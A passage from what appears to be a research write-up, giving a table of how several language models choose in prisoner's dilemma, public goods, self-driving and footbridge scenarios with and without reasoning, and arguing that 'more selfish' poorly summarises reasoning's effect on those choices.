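| Prisoner's dilemma with no history, average of seven models | Yes | 97% cooperated | 43% |
| Public goods, GPT-4o with 15 steps | Yes | 96% contributed | 33% |
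| Public goods, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 99% contributed | 93% |
| Self-driving car, average score for saving the larger group | Yes | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Public goods, GPT-4o and o1 | No | 96% contributed | 20% |
| Footbridge with the scene described, GPT-4o and o3 | No | 0% would push | 43% |

The comparisons within one model show that reasoning can reverse a choice that has no correct answer. They also support a limited version of the claim that reasoning makes models more calculating, because the consequences of a choice often had more influence when the model reasoned. In a single round of a game, those consequences were usually the model's own points, and in the driving scenarios they were the number of lives.

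"More selfish" is therefore a poor summary of how reasoning changes the models' choices, especially because some prompts told them to maximise their own payoff. Researchers could test how much that instruction matters by asking the same model to play for itself, for the group or with no stated goal, both with and without reasoning. The size of the effect in current frontier models is also unknown, because the 2026 studies of those models did not compare their choices with and without reasoning.
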